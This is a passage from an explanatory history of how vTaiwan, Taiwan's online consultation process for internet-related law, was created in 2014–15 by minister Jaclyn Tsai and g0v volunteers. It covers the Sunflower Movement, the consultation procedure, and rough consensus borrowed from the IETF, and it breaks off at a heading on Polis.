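# The creation of vTaiwan, 2014–15: Jaclyn Tsai, g0v and public consultation on internet law

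## Taiwan in 2014: g0v, the Sunflower Movement and the government's failed online forums

vTaiwan is a public consultation process for laws about the internet and online business in Taiwan. Jaclyn Tsai, a minister in the cabinet, and volunteers from g0v (pronounced "gov-zero"), a community that builds open-source software for public use, set it up between mid-2014 and early 2015. Ministries bring questions to it, anyone can join the discussion, and the officials who write the law are supposed to use what comes out. In a 2018 report the government's planning agency, the 國家發展委員會 (in English the National Development Council), traced the idea to the Sunflower Movement, the protest in which students occupied Taiwan's legislature in the spring of 2014, and to a proposal that Tsai made that December. The quarrel over how much the public could see and say before officials settled a policy was older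 than either.

### How a bill becomes law

Ministry officials draft most government bills. The draft then goes to the Executive Yuan, the cabinet headed by the premier, where a minister without portfolio usually chairs meetings to review the text and settle differences between ministries. After the cabinet adopts the bill at its weekly meeting, the bill goes to the Legislative Yuan, a single chamber of 113 members, for committee review and three readings. Legislators can also introduce their own bills, and they can rewrite the cabinet's bills or decline to act on them.

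A minister without portfolio sits in the cabinet but heads no ministry. The minister can bring several ministries together, review their drafts and press them to act, but has no department to carry out decisions and cannot issue regulations in a ministry's name. The minister keeps the job only as long as the premier wants.

A minister without portfolio could bring people together but did not control a ministry's data, as an episode that began in October 2012 illustrates. The Ministry of the Interior had opened a website where people could look up house sale prices, and it kept crashing under the load. Three days after the launch, four Google engineers put the same data on a map that worked. Simon Chang, a minister without portfolio who had himself worked at Google, invited them to a round table. According to g0v, which plainly sympathises with the engineers, they responded with detailed suggestions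 for working together. The media then began to contrast the engineers' budget of NT$500 with the official "million-dollar disaster". The ministry blamed the engineers' data-gathering for its outages, and on 14 November it replaced every street address on its site with an image file, which made the data much harder for programs to collect. The engineers' map closed soon afterwards.

### g0v and the forked government

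That same October the government advertised its "Economic Power-Up Plan" with a forty-second film whose message was that the plan was too complicated to explain and viewers should just go along with it. So many viewers reported the film to YouTube as abuse that the site's automated system suspended the government's account for two days. Wu Tai-hui, then an engineer at the chip designer MediaTek, recalled the film's line about many things speeding up. "All I saw was a lot of tax money burning faster," he told 陳 for *阿宅的鍵盤革命* (2015), a journalism thesis on Taiwan's civic hackers.

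Wu and three friends had entered Yahoo's Open Hack Day, a 24-hour programming contest, planning to build an online window-shopping tool. At the last minute they dropped that plan and made a chart of the national budget instead. It showed each agency as a shape sized in proportion to its spending, and users could rate how useful they found each item. The demonstration won NT$50,000.

Projects like this tend to end with the contest. To keep this one going, one of the four, Chia-liang Kao, registered a domain name that spelled "gov" with a zero in place of the o. Anyone on an agency's website could change that one character in the address and reach the volunteers' alternative, if they had built one. In programming, a "fork" is a copy of a project that other people develop in their own direction, and the owners of the original can merge the changes back in if they like them. Forking the government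 meant doing the same with public services. Volunteers would build a better version of a bad official website instead of complaining about it, and the agency would be free to adopt their work.

The four founders spent the prize on a hackathon, a one-day event where people pitch projects in the morning, look for teammates and present their work in the evening. It took place on 1 December 2012 and filled an 80-seat auditorium at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy. Large hackathons followed about every two months. Kao (2014), in *g0v @ 電子治理研究中心*, counted more than 30 events, large and small, and more than 50 projects in the first 24 months. Nobody ran g0v as a whole or could speak for it, which made it difficult for reporters on deadline to cover.

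An agency also needs the legal right to use volunteers' work. In January 2013, more than thirty people copied the Ministry of Education's standard Chinese dictionary, which had over 160,000 entries on a site the ministry had hardly upgraded in seventeen years, and turned it overnight into structured data and prototype apps. The ministry did not allow redistribution, so the volunteers claimed fair use and kept the project strictly non-profit. They also gave up all rights in their own contributions through CC0, a public-domain declaration, so that the ministry could use them without asking. g0v reports that after some months the ministry accepted the fair-use claim and worked with the volunteers on its dictionaries of Taiwanese and Hakka. The ministry did not release its Chinese dictionary data until March 2015, and then under a licence that forbids sharing altered versions.

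The method eventually worked with one ministry, after a similar effort had failed with another. Open licences removed an excuse for refusing the work without giving any agency a reason to want it.

Kao also thought open source let people who disagreed work together, an idea that faced a hard test in the spring of 2014. He told 陳 that supporters and opponents of nuclear power could share one platform for radiation data and argue from the same data.

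### The Sunflower Movement

In June 2013 Taiwan signed an agreement with China that would open service industries on each side to firms from the other. Critics called it a "black box". According to European Democracy Hub, the negotiators had barely consulted the affected industries, and the public heard of the deal only a few days before the signing.

推動網路中立性立法's *如何防護民主自由* (2013), a set of slides by campaigners for a net-neutrality law, explains why a business could not easily tell from the agreement's text whether it was covered. The negotiators had listed the sectors by a World Trade Organization scheme. The contents of those sectors followed a provisional United Nations product list, and in practice officials would convert the result into Taiwan's own industrial classification. E-commerce had no category of its own. Online businesses were classified by what they did, except that pure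 internet retailers were grouped with mail-order firms.

Taiwan also had no law on how the legislature should oversee agreements with China, which were not ordinary treaties because the constitution does not treat China as a foreign country. On 17 March 2014 the agreement went to the full chamber after a hasty review (陳, 2016, *我國公共政策網路參與機制之研究*). The next evening protesters climbed into the legislature and stayed. They left on 10 April, after the speaker, Wang Jin-pyng, had promised that a law on overseeing such agreements would come first. The occupation lasted 24 days, counting both the first and the last, though published figures vary. Audrey Tang, a g0v programmer who was there and later worked on vTaiwan, gave 21 days in an interview with Frenkiel (2016, *Civic Hacking and our Political Future*) and 22 elsewhere.

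The fullest inside account of g0v's part is Tang's talk *0th Sunflower Digital Camp*. It is told as a fable, with Academia Sinica in place of the legislature to protect the people involved. On the first night, Tang went to help broadcast what looked like one more street protest. A broadcaster was already there with cameras and a desktop computer but no usable connection. Tang had a phone with a good signal but no way to link it to the desktop. A student then handed over his laptop, saying he would not be using it that night. Tang did not yet know why, but they used the laptop to get the pictures out.

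Over the following weeks the volunteers gathered the video feeds on one page, and a fast typist inside the chamber kept up a running text version. After rumours of injuries inside sent a crowd pushing towards the building on 22 March, the volunteers put up a screen outside so that people could see for themselves. They also ran two 350-metre cables to connect the chamber and the surrounding streets in one network. The page of feeds drew about half a million visitors when users of PTT, a popular bulletin board, crowdfunded front-page newspaper advertisements for it. On 1 April, two weeks into the occupation, a tool that volunteers had been building for eight months went online. Business owners could enter a company's name or registration number to see how the agreement would affect it. The tool addressed the problem of the three classifications about as directly as anyone could, though it came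 nine months after the agreement was signed.

Tang described all this as neutral. The night of 18 March had persuaded Tang that only a neutral network could connect the people on both sides of a wall, and that communication reduces conflict. g0v volunteers acted on this principle on 29 March, when a group in white held a counter-protest and asked for help with broadcasting. The volunteers helped and gave the group written instructions for the next time. European Democracy Hub nonetheless calls g0v's stance in these weeks oppositional, with some justification. On 27 March g0v people put up a site where citizens could find their legislator's telephone number, call, and demand an oversight law before any review of the agreement, which was also what the protesters were demanding. Tang told Frenkiel that being neutral "means to remove asymmetries" and that taking no action often amounts to conservatism.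 By that definition one can be neutral and still help one side much more than the other, if that side starts out knowing less. Providing cables and cameras seems neutral in the ordinary sense, but the telephone site does not, and it gave a government official deciding in mid-2014 whether to trust these volunteers reason to hesitate.

The occupation also became a place for organised discussion. By Tang's account, some twenty civil-society organisations hosted conversations in the streets, posted the results each day, and after three weeks had converged on "something very solid". But ETBlue (2015) recalled in *動民主血淚史* that the online tools were of no use in the street deliberations. ETBlue, the online name of Lan Yi-ting, was an interface designer in g0v who had spent much of 2013 on Dynamic Democracy, the group's attempt at an online system for making policy. She had one more chance to try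 the tools that summer, when the government was the host.

### Consultation after the decision

Ministries already had websites, Facebook pages, online forums and mailboxes that citizens could write to. *政府因應公民運用網路參與施政意見表達之研究* (陳, 周 and colleagues, 2015), a study commissioned by the National Development Council, drew on four focus groups with 21 officials, academics, activists and people from online media, and on long interviews with six more people. The researchers concluded that most of the official sites had become publicity tools, where agencies posted finished policies and hoped to persuade people. Replies were slow and written in stiff official language. People had little trust in the government, partly because of their earlier experience with these channels, and they wanted to take part from the beginning. A sample of 27 people cannot show how widely the public held these views, and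 the fieldwork began only after the occupation, which had given people new reasons for such complaints. However, the officials in the sample had no obvious reason to criticize their own websites.

The government responded to the Sunflower Movement with a national conference on trade and economic policy, which had an online part called the National e-Forum on Trade and Economics. According to the National Development Council's *Public Policy e-Participation* (2015), the organisers met members of online communities on 21 May and 7 June 2014. On 9 June they began posting topics on Loomio, a New Zealand platform where people discuss a proposal and then agree to it or block it. A press report in g0v's *Loomio 新聞翻譯* called this use of the software a first for Taiwan.

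Few people took part in the e-forum. ETBlue later said that those who did mostly talked past one another, and it ended without any meaningful discussion. Even so, a year later the National Development Council listed the conference as an example of using social media properly to widen participation. The council also learned from the experience. The conference's summary report, in July, called for a permanent online platform, and the council opened one, called Join, in stages from February 2015.

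In a talk in December 2015, ETBlue addressed why so few people had taken part in the e-forum. She was speaking at an evening that Taiwan's Open Culture Foundation held with Loomio's founders, and the foundation's notes, *Loomio、審議、動民主* (開放文化基金會, 2015), record the talk. She and Lu Chia-hua, who runs public deliberations for a living, had divided the life of a policy into five stages. *Blulu 量表 (Alpha) 下半場* (Lu and ETBlue, 2015) lists them as problem definition, planning, legislation, execution and evaluation. The e-forum opened in the third stage, when the trade agreement was already before the legislature. Wellington City Council in New Zealand had used the same software in the first or second stage, to collect ideas for an alcohol strategy. ETBlue considered Wellington's consultation a success and Taiwan's a failure.

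The comparison is weak evidence about timing, because the two cases differed in other ways that she listed herself. Wellington assigned officials to guide the discussion and brought in experts to supply facts, while the e-forum had neither. It is also unclear whether Wellington's council used the results. The notes from 開放文化基金會 record Benjamin Knight of Loomio saying that the council adopted them. ETBlue added underneath that Knight had said in a smaller conversation the same evening that the council ignored the discussion in the end and decided as it pleased.

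ETBlue's stronger evidence is that various citizens' groups boycotted the e-forum, by her account because it came so late. They wanted to help set the agenda and to get an answer from the government at the end. The National Development Council had asked for help with the discussion in between, on a text that its own side had already signed. Better software would not have changed this. ETBlue, who had spent two years building such software, told her audience that the tool was the least important part and that how early people joined mattered more. The later they join, she argued, the less they trust the process and the less willing they are to put work into it.

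## How the project was set up, and who ran it

In June 2014, while the e-forum was receiving few comments, another part of the cabinet began work on the laws governing business on the internet. Jaclyn Tsai, the minister in charge, ran this programme for six months before she took it to g0v. Most of vTaiwan's early subjects came from the programme.

### Tsai and the Virtual World Law Adjustment Program

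Tsai entered politics after a long legal career. She took a law degree at National Taiwan University and was a district court judge from 1982 to 1991. She then worked at IBM for seven years, as general counsel first for Taiwan and later for the Greater China region. In 1998 she founded the law firm Lee, Tsai & Partners. Global Law Experts' professional profile, *Jaclyn Tsai*, lists her fields as technology law, mergers and investment. She joined President Ma Ying-jeou's cabinet in November 2013 as a minister without portfolio. She also headed the Mongolian and Tibetan Affairs Commission, but that post didn't help her with internet law, for which she had to work through the ministries responsible for the statutes.

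The Virtual World Law Adjustment Program was her proposal. ("Virtual world" was the official English for anything that happened online.) vTaiwan's *About Us*, a page on the programme's official website, gives its purpose as removing legal obstacles to online business and encouraging the internet industry. Ten issues came first:

- cross-border companies and intellectual property
- electronic finance
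- tax on online transactions
- telework
- distance education
- telemedicine
- consumer protection
- online crime and personal data
- open government data
- online civic participation

Tsai's staff planned to study foreign law, hold forums and public hearings, and negotiate between ministries. They also planned to collect opinions online and build a consensus from them, though the page has no details on how.

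The dates come from g0v's *vTaiwan 議題盤點* (2017), an inventory of cases in which Audrey Tang and a fellow contributor, Shu-yang Lin, recorded the project's milestones. The programme's kickoff meeting was in June 2014, with Tsai in charge and the National Development Council's Regulatory Reform Center assisting. In July, half a year before the platform for discussing cases was built, Tsai asked each ministry to propose at least one internet-related case for public consultation.

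Tsai described her aims most plainly in August 2015, after the first results were in. She told reporters in San Francisco that Taiwan's new company law broke with decades of thinking shaped by manufacturing, and that the changes were tailored to start-ups. Her remarks appear in the official report of a trip to promote Taiwan to founders and investors in the United States. She spoke as a technology lawyer who wanted companies to set up in Taiwan, and her aims had little to do with the dispute over China that had brought protesters into the streets the year before.

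### The telework meeting and the hackathon

Telework exposed a weakness in the usual way of consulting people. A ministry that wants to change labour rules can invite unions and employers' associations, but people who work from home for scattered clients tend to belong to neither. Officials met to discuss telework on 9 December 2014. The slides Tang presented six months later, *From g0v to gov* (唐, 2015), include the quotation "We can't find teleworker representatives", followed by a question about whether the listeners would like to form a union. The question seems half joking, but it was reasonable to put to a room of programmers. Tang, for one, worked remotely as a freelance consultant.

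On 20 December, eleven days after that meeting, Tsai attended g0v's hackathon. Tang's slides list another question under her name, which was whether Taiwanese start-ups could stop registering in the Cayman Islands. Founders registered there because Taiwan's company law gave them and their investors too little room to write their own terms. The following summer, Ronald Chwang, one of the investors Tsai met in San Francisco, told her delegation that setting up a company in the Caymans was still simpler in practice. He was told in reply that going to court was cheaper and quicker in Taiwan.

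Tang's slides, the account nearest in time, condense what Tsai said into a few lines, so her exact words remain uncertain, but the substance is clearer. According to the g0v inventory, she proposed that the government and civil society together create an online way of making policy by consensus. In *A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy*, a New York Times article, Tang (2019) describes the proposal as a neutral platform where different online communities could exchange policy ideas. Tsai, who had a programme but no department, pitched it to the volunteers as any of them would pitch a project.

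The National Development Council soon listed the resulting website among its own plans. A news item reposted by the SAMENA Council, a telecommunications industry body, describes a workshop for more than a hundred senior officials, where the speakers included leaders of internet communities. The National Development Council planned to launch a "public policy website" called vTaiwan the following month, with online participants also meeting in person. The site opened in February 2015 with two topics, closely held companies and equity-based crowdfunding. Discussion of the first began on 1 February, six weeks after the hackathon.

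### Who approached whom

Later accounts differ on how the project was set up. *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) says the Ma government invited Sunflower activists to create a platform for communicating better with young people. Tang's 2019 article also says the administration reached out to g0v, but to heal the rift caused by the trade agreement. In a talk transcribed on SayIt, Tang placed the project's creation entirely in 2014, "right after the Sunflower movements", and said Tsai acted because government was slow compared with new technology. *Launching an open government platform in Taiwan* (Increment, 2021) calls Tsai the digital minister, a title first used when Tang took office in October 2016, and says the platform took one month to build, when it took six weeks.

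vTaiwan's own account of its origins is inconsistent. On an information page for newcomers, its current volunteers date the project's creation to 2015 in one paragraph and to the aftermath of the 2014 movement in another. The Chinese text appears to credit g0v with the proposal, while the English text, labelled a ChatGPT translation, credits the government. An ambiguous Chinese phrase may explain the difference in credit. It can mean "after g0v made a proposal" or "after a proposal at g0v", and g0v also uses the word for "proposal" to mean a hackathon pitch. The second reading agrees with the milestones and with Tang's article.

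On the dates, then, both camps have something. The programme and the pitch belong to 2014, the working site to 2015.

The claim about reaching the young is partly right. On 18 December 2014, two days before the hackathon, the cabinet set up a council on innovation and entrepreneurship, and one of its stated aims was to find a way forward for young people. The research project that supplied this council with legal studies also supported Tsai's programme. So the government was thinking of young people that week, but mainly as people who might start companies. None of the programme's ten issues concerned the trade agreement or the oversight of dealings with China, the issues the protesters had cared about. Tsai appealed to everyone at the hackathon rather than to activists in particular, though some of those present had laid cables at the occupation.

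The Sunflower Movement probably influenced Tsai's choice of partner more than her choice of subjects. Tang writes that g0v came to the government's attention through its work during the occupation, and without that, a minister looking for teleworkers might not have thought of a hackathon. The movement may also have helped put civic participation on the programme's list, since the kickoff came two months after the protesters went home, but any technology lawyer could have drawn up the rest of the list a year earlier.

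The subjects vTaiwan went on to discuss show that the agenda was largely Tsai's. Tang's slides of June 2015 show eleven subjects on the site, including telework, telemedicine, online tax, privacy, online courses and the definition of open data. Nearly all of them fall under headings that Tsai's programme had already chosen. The volunteers had much more influence over how the subjects were discussed. They turned a plan for forums and hearings into a site that they ran under their own rules.

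### The people

Tang was both a g0v contributor and an adviser to the minister's programme. In a question-and-answer page that g0v contributors compiled in 2016, Tang lists a post as adviser to the Virtual World Law Adjustment Program from 2014 to 2015. In a later interview, Tang dated this first project with the public sector to around the end of 2014. Yet when the programme held its first public consultation meeting, on 12 March 2015, Tang was introduced in the official minutes as "g0v唐鳳" (Tang of g0v), alongside Tsai, a lawyer, an accountant, a law professor and a "youth adviser". Someone reading the minutes would take Tang for an outsider and would not learn that Tang also advised the programme. Years later, in an interview published by moda, Taiwan's digital ministry, Tang instead spoke of having helped to launch vTaiwan "as an advisor to the cabinet".

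Tang was the central figure among the volunteers. In g0v's *vTaiwan 外媒採訪常見 QA*, a page of answers for foreign journalists, a contributor named Billy recalled a strong community led by Tang. Billy helped with the technology, moderated the forum and relayed online comments into live meetings.

Tang's slides end with thanks to nearly forty people, most of them under online names. ETBlue is listed first, at the head of a group from Dynamic Democracy, the earlier attempt at a policy-making system. Chia-liang Kao, the g0v co-founder, appears near the end beside Tsai and Lu Chia-hua, the deliberation specialist. The slides don't list what each person did, so it is hard to tell how much Kao did beyond lending the project his standing in the community. The inclusion of the Dynamic Democracy group shows that vTaiwan took on people who had already tried to build such a system and had watched the e-forum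 fail.

Some of these volunteers were also officials. Peggy Lo, whom Tang thanked, worked at the Ministry of Health and Welfare. The programmer known as TonyQ joined the administration in January 2015 and worked at the Executive Yuan. ETBlue named both on the 2016 page to show that people from the open-source community had held government jobs before that year's change of government. TonyQ is not on Tang's list of thanks, though, and seems to have mattered more as a friend inside the cabinet's offices than as a builder of the site.

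The core group on the government's side was small. Tsai's office supplied staff, including the senior specialist Chang Li-ling, and Lo Ching-jung directed the Regulatory Reform Center. Both travelled to the United States with Tsai and a researcher from the Science and Technology Law Institute (STLI), part of the Institute for Information Industry. Nicole Chan headed STLI when the project began. Tang described her role as connecting ordinary government with internet governance, in which every affected group takes part. Tang also recalled that the head of the National Development Council supported the project and that Simon Chang, the former Google engineer, took part as the cabinet's chief information officer. People soon wanted more than a forum on technology law, including a place for petitions. That went beyond Tsai's brief, and discussion of where to house it led towards Join.

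Several people who appear in articles about vTaiwan became involved later. Journalists have sought out Lisa's criticisms of the project, but she joined in October 2016 and began running its volunteer meetings in September 2017, so her account of the founding is second-hand. Colin Megill co-founded Polis, the opinion-mapping software that vTaiwan first used in July 2015. It is less clear whether Jason Hsu, an activist who became a legislator, was involved from the start. MIT Technology Review credits him with helping to create the platform, but no name on Tang's list is recognisably his.

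When Tang was preparing to enter the cabinet in 2016, "@jaclyn" took over hosting vTaiwan's small hackathons. This was evidently Tsai, who had left office that May. Increment reports her remark that a minister and a hacker had never before traded places.

### Proposer, editors and moderators

vTaiwan divided the work among three parties, which Billy sets out on the page for journalists. The proposer was the public body with a question to put. The Ministry of Economic Affairs brought closely held companies, for example, and the Financial Supervisory Commission brought crowdfunding. STLI's staff were the editors, who turned the proposer's material into text that an outsider could follow and answered questions of law. The g0v volunteers were the moderators. They put the material online, kept the discussion in order and invited active participants to the working groups.

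Ministries also commissioned STLI, which supplied the editors, to write some of the drafts. According to the g0v inventory, these included the chapter on closely held companies, which STLI wrote with the law professor Shao Ching-ping. The institute was therefore explaining to the public a ministry proposal that it had helped to write. This made its answers well informed, but participants who objected to the draft were addressing one of its authors, which they could not have known from the title "editor".

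Officials and STLI's researchers did this work as part of their jobs, while the volunteers were unpaid and covered some of the costs themselves. Tang had been paying for stenographers at meetings, but said in 2016 that this would have to stop because a minister's salary was less than half of Tang's income at the time.

It is harder to say who owned vTaiwan, because it had two websites. The programme used an official site for minutes, ministries' presentations and announcements. The discussion took place on the other site, which Tang's slides describe as "volunteer-run" in contrast to the "government-run" Join. Before the March meeting, vTaiwan (2015), a notice on the official site, directed people to the discussion site and told them that anything posted before the meeting began might be raised there. But the programme also announced the opening of the discussion site with the words "We established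 the vTaiwan Forum", and that summer Tsai's delegation presented vTaiwan in California as one of the government's achievements. The volunteers controlled the forum, while the government controlled the drafts and decided what happened to them.

The government also chose most of the cases. Ministries nominated them at Tsai's request, and the first two topics followed the programme's timetable. Billy goes further, saying that Tsai sent vTaiwan only the cases she cared about. The volunteers influenced the choice mainly by refusing cases. They required a case to bear directly on laws or regulations and to affect mainly internet users. These requirements kept out a proposal to reform the Lawyers Act, which came from a civic group, the Judicial Reform Foundation, rather than a ministry. The foundation held the discussion on its own site, and in 2017 vTaiwan's contributors were still unsure whether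 to count it as theirs. No rule stopped citizens from writing a bill themselves, but up to that year the government had produced every final draft sent to the legislature.

No law obliged a ministry to bring a case, answer participants or follow their recommendations. The promise of a reply within seven days was the site's own rule. The programme offered only to compile opinions "as a reference" for the authorities that drafted policy, and Tang wrote in 2016 that every case had depended on officials who chose to cooperate. Tsai was partly responsible for their willingness. Hsu called this voluntary arrangement "a tiger without teeth". A later bill, the Digital Communications Act, would have required the government to support open processes of this kind, without making their results binding. Tang described it as a way to secure lasting support for such processes without committing the government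 to vTaiwan in particular. The bill was still before the legislature in 2018, more than three years after the site opened.

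## The procedure and the aim of rough consensus

No law obliged a ministry to listen, so the volunteers' influence depended on how they ran the discussion. They took part of their method from the United States, where agencies generally publish a proposed regulation and take comments from anyone before adopting it. Large companies and trade associations use this right most. In 2009 researchers at Cornell University started RegulationRoom, an experimental website meant to bring in people who don't usually comment.

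### Three obstacles

In *Rulemaking 2.0*, Farina and Newhart (2013) described three obstacles to public participation, drawing on five proposed regulations that the Cornell team had opened for discussion. First, many people never learn that a regulation is coming, because the official gazette doesn't reach them. Second, those who hear of it often don't know how to contribute usefully. They are used to influencing government through elections and opinion polls, so they write that they are for or against the proposal, but the agency needs facts and reasons because it isn't allowed to decide by counting preferences. The third obstacle is the amount of material. A proposal to require electronic recorders in most commercial vehicles took up 95 manuscript pages, plus more than 170 on costs and benefits, and two linked proposals on mortgages came to 773 pages.

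Farina and Newhart thought that the common explanation for people's silence, that each has too little at stake, was only part of the answer, since many small truckers were convinced that the recorders would put them out of business. The people the team did reach knew things that officials didn't. For example, borrowers warned that if lenders could answer complaints orally, people would believe an error had been corrected when it was still in the lender's records.

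The Cornell team had picked regulations where newcomers were likely to have something to add, and advised agencies to do the same. They also failed to change the habits of large organisations, which kept sending long letters near the deadline. Only a handful of the site's thousands of comments came from people who said they worked for a big regulated firm or a national association. This is a serious gap if newcomers and large organisations are meant to answer each other.

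vTaiwan's volunteers knew this work, and Tang's slides of June 2015 cite it. According to Liz Barry (2016), who wrote about the project for the American site Civicist, they took three things from RegulationRoom: a way of finding the people a rule would affect, glossaries to prevent pointless quarrels over definitions, and a dedicated team of moderators. They added the working groups themselves, and had the participants write the final synthesis.

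### Which cases qualified

Tang's slides give four conditions for a case:

- The people mainly affected must be internet users.
- The case must bear directly on a law or regulation.
- The first round of discussion must last at least 30 days.
- The question must be open-ended, with no preset solution.

The condition about internet users made it defensible to consult people only online, but it was easy to apply too broadly. A commentary published on PNN, the news site of Taiwan's public broadcaster, treats Uber as plainly a matter for internet users because nobody else would order the service. But taxi drivers who have never used a discussion forum can also lose fares to Uber.

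The ban on preset solutions addressed the complaint that had caused the e-forum to fail, that the government asked for opinions after it had decided. The volunteers seem to have interpreted the ban loosely. At the public meeting of 12 March 2015 on closely held companies, a lawyer criticised the wording of Article 1 of the draft, according to the official minutes from vTaiwan (2015). The ministry therefore already had a draft with numbered articles five days before the working group formed. In practice, "no preset solution" must have meant that the text could still change.

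### From proposal to final text

On g0v's page for foreign journalists, the volunteers divide the procedure into four stages of about a month each, though drafting can take longer.

To prepare a consultation, a ministry, as proposer, submits the question it wants to discuss. The editors at STLI rewrite the material and convert it for the web, and the ministry checks their version for accuracy. The moderators then post a page with explanatory slides and a glossary instead of a stack of official documents.

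In the discussion stage, anyone could comment on a forum that ran on the open-source software Discourse. The moderators had 24 hours to answer questions about procedure. The editors had seven days to answer questions in their field, mainly law, and the ministry had seven days to answer questions about its own policy. Each ministry posted under its own username and could call another ministry into the conversation. This must have appealed to Tsai, whose job was to get ministries to talk to one another. By the end of the stage, the moderators had a set of comments and official replies, and they knew which participants had been most active.

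In the drafting stage, the moderators invite those active participants to a working group, which meets in person or online. The group turns the discussion into a list of specific recommendations, and the list becomes the forum's next topic. Seven days after each meeting, the ministry responds to the recommendations and publishes a first draft. The group then meets again to comment on the draft and propose amendments.

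At the decision stage, the ministry decides whether to issue another draft or stop. If it stops, it must reply in writing to the specific recommendations it received. The editors publish the replies with the final text, and the working group's forum stays open so people can follow what happens next.

Participants could not block a text at any stage. Barry writes that Tsai offered "binding consultation" at the hackathon, but Tsai's own summary of the last step describes something weaker, in which the government either acts on the points of consensus or explains one by one why it can't yet. A later description that vTaiwan published with its source code likewise requires agencies to say which opinions they adopted and why they could not act on the others. Officials still made the decision, though having to write down their reasons probably made it harder for them to ignore a good suggestion.

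The process was also less orderly in practice than the four stages suggest. In a television interview that Barry quotes, Tsai described a simpler rule. If people reached a consensus online, the matter was settled, and if they didn't, the government held a consultation meeting and broadcast it live. The four stages don't include such a meeting, but the government held one on closely held companies after the discussion had been open for 39 days.

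Few people went through the whole process. Tang's slides list 10,000 subscribers by mid-June 2015, of whom 250 had taken part in discussions and 45 had joined a working group. Those figures cover every subject then on the site.

### Meetings on the record

The meeting on 12 March ran from seven to nine in the evening, when people with jobs could watch. The ministries published their papers beforehand, according to vTaiwan's notice. Viewers saw live video with a running transcript and a chat channel, and Tsai said that a full stenographic record went online two or three hours after such meetings. The official minutes list each speaker's points under their name. They record four objections from the lawyer who disliked Article 1, so anyone could later compare these with the final text to see which the ministry had addressed.

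Volunteers ran the discussion because a ministry can hardly moderate a debate about its own proposal impartially. The moderators were supposed to be neutral but active, and they allowed only civil discussion. Tang's slides name the Focused Conversation Method for the meetings, in which a facilitator takes a group through the facts, then people's reactions to them, then what they mean, and finally what to do. Barry reports that three volunteers worked full time to moderate the forum. Billy, one of the moderators, told g0v's foreign journalists that the technology only helped to collect and record opinions, and that focusing them still depended on the skill of the moderators and the people chairing the meetings.

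### Rough consensus and majority voting

Rough consensus comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In 1992 Dave Clark, one of its leading engineers, said its members rejected kings, presidents and voting, and believed in "rough consensus and running code". "Running code" meant a working program counted for more than a design on paper.

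*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) gives the fullest explanation of the term. A group has full consensus when nobody has a specific objection left, even if some people would have preferred another choice. It has rough consensus when someone still objects, but the group has properly considered the objection and has good reasons for going ahead anyway. The chair judges whether the group has done so. A good chair asks whether anyone can't live with a proposal, and why, rather than whether everyone likes it, since someone always dislikes it.

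One of Resnick's examples shows how much this differs from voting. Suppose 100 engineers are ready to approve a protocol and five object that it will clog the network because it can't slow down when traffic is heavy. The protocol would pass a vote, but under rough consensus it fails until the group answers the objection, and another hundred messages of support would make no difference. The group has to add the missing mechanism or show why the protocol doesn't need it. If the group gives a good answer, the chair can go ahead even if the five are still unhappy.

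In the other example, six specialists are choosing an algorithm. Five want a well-tested one. The sixth prefers a more elegant invention, loses the argument, and gets a hundred colleagues to write in to support it. A vote would now go 101 to 5 for the invention. The chair instead asks the newcomers whether they have any new information. They have none, so the chair may declare rough consensus for the algorithm that five people support. Resnick admits this is the most controversial part of the idea.

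He also rules out ending a dispute because people have tired of arguing and given up, or because the two sides have made a trade, each dropping its objection to the other's proposal. Both leave a known fault in the text. Engineers at IETF meetings sometimes hum for or against an option instead of raising their hands, because nobody can count hums. The chair uses the hum to decide where to start the discussion, not to settle it. Barry reports that vTaiwan's volunteers also experimented with humming.

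### Why use it for internet law?

Tang had worked with the IETF, and later called it the "legislation body of the Internet", open to anyone who thought the internet would affect them. It has no formal membership. People argue by email and sometimes meet. Tang thought the meetings saved a lot of time afterwards because the people emailing each other were no longer strangers. vTaiwan alternated between forum and meeting in much the same way. Tang later described the project as applying the same open model to rules about the internet.

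The lack of members is also a practical reason not to vote because, as Resnick points out, nobody could say who would be entitled to vote. Taiwanese officials had the same problem in December 2014, when they couldn't find anyone to represent teleworkers. Nobody has a list of teleworkers, or of people who might one day found a company, so a vote on an open website would mainly show who had turned up. But an objection is worth answering whoever makes it. This seems a better argument for the method than any similarity between statutes and technical standards.

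Tang's slides set vTaiwan beside Join, the government's new participation platform:

| | vTaiwan | Join |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | Volunteers | Government |
| Stage of policy | Early consultation | Whole life cycle |
| Method | Rough consensus | Opinion polling |
| Intended participants | Online stakeholders | General public |
| Software | Open source | Not yet open source |

A poll is useful only if each person is counted once, and Join's later rules for submitting proposals, in PDIS's *Directions for Implementing Online Participation in Public Policy*, require a verified telephone number and email address. The rules also allow proposals on any matter within the cabinet's remit, while vTaiwan kept to subjects whose stakeholders might be found online. Join was meant for the general public, but 國家發展委員會's *109 年公共政策網路參與平臺公民參與情形調查報告* (2020), a survey of its members, found that 82.6 per cent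 were aged 20 to 49 and 75.6 per cent had a university education. Both shares were higher than among Taiwanese internet users in general.

### When the parties want different things

Engineers who disagree about a protocol nearly all want the network to work, while people who disagree about a law may want different things. A tax on online sales, for example, takes money from some sellers and may protect others, and explanation will not remove that conflict. Engineers can also test a program before they adopt it, and companies can ignore a standard they dislike, whereas a law binds even the people who argued against it. Resnick concedes that working through objections can become extremely difficult when large factions hold opposite views. Legislatures often settle such conflicts by trading concessions, which he forbids.

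Someone also has to decide when an objection has been properly answered. In the IETF the chair does this by comparing the proposal with the technical requirements, and an objector who thinks the chair is wrong can appeal. vTaiwan's four stages have no step for declaring a consensus or appealing. The working group wrote the recommendations itself, so moderators and officials did not summarise its views for it. After that the ministry, which had its own interest in the outcome, decided when to stop.

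The founders' closest answer is in the PNN commentary, whose writer had talked to the vTaiwan team. The team said they had designed the platform to help career officials reach decisions. These officials often know of a solution, but they are blamed if it fails and not rewarded if it works, so they shelve anything controversial until petitions and protests pile up. A public discussion makes it safer for them to act. On this account, the decision's legitimacy comes from both the number of participants and the rounds of discussion and revision behind it, which anyone can check in the videos and transcripts. People who still disagree at least understand why the others think as they do.

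This argument defends consultation reasonably well, but consensus less convincingly. The record can show that a ministry answered an objection, but a losing party may still think the answer unfair, and no technical requirement can settle the question. The method is therefore safest where most participants want the same thing, such as a company law that start-ups can use, and weakest where one group gains at another's expense. None of the four admission conditions distinguished between these cases.

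### Polis came later

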